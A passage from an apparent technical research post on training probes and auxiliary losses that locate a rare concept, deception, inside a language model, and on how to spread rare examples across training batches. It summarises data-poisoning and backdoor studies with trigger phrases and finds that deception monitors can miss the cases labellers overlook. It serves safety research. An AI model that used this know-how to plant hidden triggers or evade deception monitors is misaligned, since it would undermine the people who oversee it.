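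The calculation treats each colour as moving independently. In a real network, the colours' representations share weights, so a label on red also moves orange, and repulsion on blue also moves purple. The calculation also ignores why labels are missing. If labellers overlook most deceptive passages of a certain kind, repulsion will push that kind off the axis, and a monitor that reads the axis will be least sensitive to the deception that labellers found hardest to spot.

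### Gradient routing and absorption

Another way to fix a concept's location is to control which weights its examples can change. According to Manifund, the closest existing method to concept anchoring is gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. It masks gradients instead of adding a term to the loss. In the simplest form, the developer reserves some of the network's weights for the concept. For each labelled example of the concept, the program sets the gradient to zero for all the other weights, so the example can change only the reserved ones. Deleting the reserved weights after training should remove the concept.

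Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues proposed for dangerous knowledge, builds on this idea. The difficulty is that some of their unlabelled training data is dangerous. If those examples can change the whole network, the ordinary weights could end up storing the knowledge that the mask was meant to keep out of them.

Absorption is the tendency of such unlabelled examples to strengthen the reserved part of the network anyway. A toy model shows why this might happen. Suppose a network's response to the concept is a + b, where a comes from the reserved weights and b from the ordinary ones, and the correct response is 1. Labelled examples can raise only a, while unlabelled ones raise both. Both stop changing once a + b reaches 1, because the error is then zero, so the faster a grows, the smaller b ends up.

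If half the concept examples have labels and the examples arrive in random order, a (the reserved weights' part of the response) grows twice as fast as b (the part from the other weights). Training ends with a = 0.67 and b = 0.33, so deleting the reserved weights would remove two thirds of the response. If the labelled examples come first and raise a to 0.9, the unlabelled examples then add 0.05 to each part, and a ends at 0.95.

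The head start matters more in a deeper network. Suppose a and b are each the product of two equal weights, one per layer in a two-layer network. Each weight's gradient is then proportional to the other weight, so the stronger path grows faster. Starting from a = b = 0.01, with half the examples labelled and in random order, a ends at about 0.90 instead of 0.67. With only 8% labelled, as for pure red, it ends at about 0.58. In this model, absorption works well with incomplete labels but poorly with very sparse ones. Real networks differ in many ways, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

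Masking may have an advantage in batches where the concept is absent. If the program also prevents ordinary examples from changing the reserved weights, those weights get no gradient from such batches. An auxiliary loss on shared weights doesn't give this protection. The reserved weights' outputs can still drift, because their inputs come from earlier layers that the main loss keeps changing. Adam's momentum and weight decay can also move a weight whose current gradient is zero, unless the program exempts it. Experiments beyond the toy model are needed to measure how much these effects matter when the concept is absent for long stretches.

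Fraser argues on Manifund that a developer can calculate the side effects of suppressing an anchored concept from the angles between hidden states before making any change, but has to measure the effects of deleting routed weights. The cos²θ rule supports this for the colour autoencoder, where a small decoder turns the hidden state directly into a colour. In a deep language model, the angles would give the size of the change to the hidden state, but later layers could amplify or cancel it.

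### Labelling everything

A developer with enough resources can avoid sparse labels. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) merged hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label text in chunks and used it on over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

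Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. It has a concept module between the main network and the final layer, which scores possible tokens. The module represents each hidden state as a sum of contributions from known concepts and a remainder. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is also an exact sum of contributions. If the concept "legal language" adds 2 to a token's score, removing that concept at this stage lowers the score by exactly 2. An anchored direction has no comparable guarantee, because a network can store information about red elsewhere.

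The concept module reduced performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. The drop in performance was small and stayed constant across that range. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on the known concepts than on the remainder. At 8 billion parameters, the module made up 4% of the model, and its share would shrink in larger models.

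Dense labels solve part of the problem of rare concepts. In a standard concept bottleneck model, the type of network Steerling-8B is based on, the concept loss compares predictions with labels on every example. Text without deception therefore still trains the model to predict that deception is absent, much as repulsion keeps ordinary colours off the red axis. Labels for other concepts also help organise the hidden states in batches without deception.

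But labelling every document doesn't put deception into more of them, so most batches in the running example would still contain no positive example. Over a run of 1.2 trillion tokens, though, even a concept that appeared in only one token in a million would come up about 1.2 million times, compared with the 83 labels that fixed where the model stored red. Automatic labels are also subject to the false-alarm problem described earlier.

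## How many concept examples are enough, and how should they be spread over batches?

A model's exposure to a rare concept depends on the number of concept examples, their share of the data and their spacing over the updates. In the running example, 1,000 updates use 64,000 training examples, 64 of which contain the concept. Adding 64,000 ordinary examples keeps the number of concept examples at 64, halves their share and doubles the gaps between them. Moving all 64 concept examples into a single batch changes only their spacing. Most experiments change two of these at once, so their results can look contradictory.

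### The number of examples

The best-known evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data comes from research on deliberately corrupted training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents at random through the text to teach a rare behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned it from 250 documents, but not from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

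The gaps between these documents must also have varied widely across models. If every model had trained on batches of two million tokens, the average gap would have been about 23 updates for the smallest model and 500 for the largest.

In another test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers, with a batch size of 1. In all three cases, 50 to 90 examples of switching to German after a trigger were enough to make the model do so more than 80% of the time. With 90 such examples among 100,000, 99.9% of the updates contained none, so long runs of batches without an example don't necessarily prevent learning. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of other data. With 1,000 questions and answers in total, the number of trigger examples required rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was 16 times lower.

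These behaviours were simple, and other concepts could need a very different number of examples. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied English phrases such as "a beautiful five days". Small models trained on text with 2,448 such phrases, about 0.02% of all utterances, preferred the correct form to four corrupted ones in about 70% of tests. Models trained without any of the detected phrases still did so in 47% of tests, compared with 6% for guessing. They had learned partly from related, more common phrases such as "a few days". A concept that shares much with ordinary text may therefore need fewer examples of its own.

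The number of examples needed also depends on what the loss requires. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to label bank customers' queries by intent. For some customers, the model also had to output an assigned four-digit code. When the prompt didn't show the code, 16 appearances in training were typically enough for the model to rank the right code first among all 10,000 possibilities. When the prompt showed the code, the model learned to copy it, and after 64 appearances it still had almost no memory of it. An auxiliary loss that a model can satisfy through a shortcut could waste concept examples in the same way.

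### Density and frequency

Souly and colleagues also tested different ways of spreading the examples over batches. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, using batches of 1,024 sequences. The rare behaviour made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in the batches that contained it, and these batches came at every update, every second update or every fifth update.

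At a given density, the model needed about the same number of examples at all three frequencies, but it needed more at higher densities. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of updates on the behaviour as well as a certain number of examples. About 1,000 examples are spread over ten batches at a density of 10%, but over only two at 50%.

For a rare concept, this favours spreading the examples thinly. But even the sparsest of these batches contained about 100 examples of the behaviour, and the batches were never more than five updates apart, so the test doesn't cover the case of one concept example every 16 updates.

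### When the share matters

Other experiments found that the share does matter. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the smaller set memorised them better. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, 2,000 corrupted examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, but both numbers may have been large enough.

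Ordinary examples can also make a rare effect stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. The original model never answered in German after being fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the instruction, for prompts that had a different name or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. More training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

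Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the 5,000 lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Lists without the name resolve the ambiguity. If n is the number of rare examples, m the number of ordinary ones, and q their similarity from 0 to 1, the expected strength of the effect is

strength = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

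With the illustrative constants a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 rare examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 similar examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. In the experiments, replacing the ordinary number lists with general instructions likewise produced no German answers.

For a loss on deception, this suggests including honest answers to the kinds of questions that also draw deceptive answers. Random web text provides less contrast, even in large amounts.

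### A test of batch size

Clarke and colleagues also trained on 500 rare and 100,000 ordinary lists at five batch sizes, making ten passes through the data in every run. The empty-batch formula gives the share of batches without a rare example.

| Batch size | Rare examples per batch, on average | Batches without any | Highest rate of German answers in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 92% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
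| 32 | 0.16 | 85% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 64 | 0.32 | 73% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 128 | 0.64 | 53% | 30%, 0%, 0% |
| 256 | 1.27 | 28% | 24%, 2%, 24% |

The effect appeared only with large batches, although the number and share of rare examples were the same throughout. This is the most direct sign that batches without rare examples can do harm, but it isn't conclusive, because smaller batches also make each update noisier and increase the number of updates. One rare example per batch isn't a strict threshold either, since with 1,500 rare examples the highest rates were between 42% and 62% even when batches contained an average of 0.48 of them.

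GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, learned its German behaviour with a batch size of 1. One possible reason is that its training examples showed the German answers directly, while the number lists gave only a weak statistical signal that noise could hide. An auxiliary loss with correct labels also gives a direct signal, so empty batches may interfere with it less than they did with learning from the number lists.

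### Early, late and spaced examples

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the number of appearances at eight and varied when the codes appeared. They scored memory at the end of training as log₂(10,000 / rank of the correct code), so a code ranked first scores 13.3. The table gives median scores for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Position of the eight appearances | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
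|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

At a constant learning rate, the model retained later examples better because less training followed them. When the learning rate fell toward zero, the last examples barely changed the model.

One experiment tested spacing by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on codes that each appeared twice, with 16, 63 or 125 updates in between. The 125-update gap left a stronger memory than the 16-update gap, whether the second appearance came halfway through training or near the end. Because the learning rate was decaying, a longer gap also put the first appearance earlier in training, when each example had more effect, so this result may not contradict the idea that shorter gaps are better.

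Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with examples placed at the beginning, at the end, or evenly throughout training. Spreading them evenly worked best. Examples at the beginning had mostly lost their effect by the end of training, and examples at the end worked well only if there were about 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. Wei and colleagues similarly found that models can forget text that stops appearing during pretraining.

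Bunching repeats of the same text is especially wasteful. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models on the same billion tokens several times over, changing only the order. Repeating each section many times in a row raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the sections within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01. The exact interval between repeats therefore seems to matter little, as long as they are far apart.

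### How much replay prevents forgetting?

A very small share of the data can be enough to preserve what a model already knows. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text. They mixed in 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of pretraining data, drawn at random. A share of 1% limited forgetting without making the model worse at its new task. At that share, if they kept the batch size of 32 from the smallest models' pretraining, about 72% of those models' fine-tuning batches contained no pretraining data.

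In their fitted formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger. For fine-tuning on program code, a replay share of r is equivalent to multiplying the number of parameters by 1 + 1,512r. This reduces the part of forgetting that depends on model size by a factor of 1.8 with 0.1% replay, 5.4 with 1%, and 14 with 5%.

However, replay protects only what appears in the replayed examples. If one pretraining example in 1,000 contains the concept, 1% replay puts it in one fine-tuning example out of 100,000. Over 12,000 updates with batches of 32, that comes to about four concept examples. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the amount of replay during training, but the method still needs a pool that covers whatever the developer wants to keep. For a rare concept, a developer has to add examples deliberately, as Du and colleagues did when they combined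 ProCon with 1,000 safety examples.

The share of training given to a set of examples also depends on whether one counts input tokens, tokens in the loss, or updates. In *Forget About It* (2025), replayed mathematics examples made up 1% of the input tokens while a model learned to answer legal questions. The loss covered only answers, and the legal answers were short, so the mathematics examples supplied about 11% of the tokens in the loss. They were scheduled in roughly 400 of about 740 updates.

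### Comparing ways to compose batches

Suppose a developer has 64,000 training examples, 64 of them concept examples. The table compares ways to compose batches, with 64,000 examples processed in total under each. The last column gives the factor that, multiplied by the loss on each concept example, restores its natural influence if the program divides the summed loss by the batch size.

| Method | Updates | Mean gap in updates | Concept share | Uses of each concept example | Loss weight |
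|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, batches of 64 | 1,000 | 16 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| One in every 16th batch | 1,000 | 16 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| One in every batch | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6% | 16 | 0.064 |
| 64 in every 16th batch | 1,000 | 16 | 6.2% | 62 | 0.016 |
| Random, batches of 1,024 | 62 | 1.6 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| One in every batch, mostly synthetic | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6% | 1 | 0.064 |

**Random sampling** preserves the natural base rate and adds no repetition. Its costs are noisy concept gradients and occasional long gaps.

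**Regular spacing** removes the long gaps without changing the number or share of examples. Lazy regularisation worked well at the same interval, though its penalty could be computed on any batch. The program has to carry fractions of an example over from batch to batch, because a quota set separately for each batch can round to zero. The method in *When to Review* (2026), which schedules old examples for review, multiplies their target share by the batch size and rounds down. In the running example, the result is 0.064 before rounding, so no batch would get a concept example.

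**A quota of one concept example per batch** ensures that no batch lacks one. The developer needs to apply the weight of 0.064 to the main loss on that example as well as to the auxiliary loss. Otherwise, next-token training would include deceptive text about 16 times as often as the original data did, which could teach the model to write more of it.

Under Adam, the weight has nearly its full effect on parameters where the main loss dominates, but it cancels out in parameters that only the concept loss affects. These parameters can move about four times as far as they would under random sampling.

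The weight also keeps a probe trained on these batches from overestimating how common the concept is. Without it, an example to which the probe gives a 50% probability would have only about a 6% probability of being a concept example at the natural prevalence.

Repetition is the other cost. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could train on the same examples up to 64 times before overfitting. With one concept example per batch, each of the 64 would reach that limit after about 4,100 updates. Estimates of what repeats are worth vary:

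- Chai and Xiong found that a second pass through a whole pretraining set was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of new text after about four or five passes, or ten when the model trained on much more text relative to its size.
- In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, using 5,000 rare examples ten times worked almost as well as using 50,000 once (72% to 77% German answers, compared with 84%).
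- *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found a hidden cost. In one stress test, a model drilled on repeated solutions lost 72.9 points after further fine-tuning, or 39.6 points with a little replay. A model trained on the solutions once lost nothing.

**Full concept batches** at regular intervals resemble the separate concept streams of RMU and circuit breakers. They give an accurate average gradient and plenty of pairs for a contrastive loss. But with only 64 different examples, the model has seen each one 64 times after about 1,000 updates, and the gaps are as long as before. The density tests also suggest that a model learns less from each example when many share a batch. For a contrastive loss, using two concept examples per batch would take fewer resources, raise the share to 3.1% and require a weight of 0.032.

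**Larger batches** shorten the gaps without changing the base rate or repeating any examples. However, the same computation then gives one-sixteenth as many updates, which can hurt the main loss. Gradient accumulation has the same drawback and only saves memory.

Synthetic examples can replace repetition. The developer would need 936 of them to fill 1,000 batches without reusing any examples. Variety seems worth the effort. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), extending training on one repeated statement from 24 to 192 updates didn't help a model apply the new fact, while varied prompts about it improved accuracy. Misra and Mahowald also found that models learned the rare phrase they studied better when its wording varied than when it repeated a narrower set of words.

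Synthetic examples may share a style that the rest of the data lacks. If they do, Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that adding ordinary text would strengthen the link between the concept and that style. A probe could then detect the generator's style instead of deception. The developer can reduce this risk by having the same generator write matching examples without the concept.

For the running example, if there are at least several hundred different concept examples, one per batch with a reduced weight seems the best starting point. With only 64, regular spacing or larger batches would be safer for a long run.

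### An experiment that would isolate spacing

To find out whether composition matters in itself, researchers could fine-tune a model for 10,240 updates with batches of 64. Every run would use the same 640 concept examples once each, along with the same ordinary examples. Only the placement would differ:

- one concept example in every 16th batch
- all 640 placed at random
- ten in every 160th batch
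- 64 in every 1,024th batch

The program would divide the concept loss by a fixed number, not by the number of concept examples in the batch, so that the loss's total weight is the same in every run. The learning rate would stay constant, because a decaying one would give early examples more influence. Each version would need several random seeds, and a run without the concept loss would show what the main loss does by itself.

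The comparison also needs to control for the optimiser. Over 160 updates, Adam would move a parameter that only the concept uses by about 40α if one example appeared every 16 updates, but by only about 12α if all ten appeared in one batch. A second set of runs with plain gradient descent would help separate this effect from drift.

After each concept batch, and at several points before the next, the researchers would test the model on held-out concept examples. They would measure how far the hidden states had moved, how accurately the original probe and a newly fitted one detected the concept, and whether the model's behaviour had changed. Comparing gaps of different lengths between concept batches would also help show whether the drift is steady or random, because error grows faster with the gap under steady drift than under random drift.

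No published study appears to have combined an auxiliary loss with measurements of the hidden states between one concept batch and the next. Schwarzschild and colleagues came closest by varying the gap between appearances while holding their number constant, but they measured only how well the model remembered codes at the end of training. Souly and colleagues varied density and frequency, and Clarke and colleagues varied batch size, but both studies measured only behaviour.
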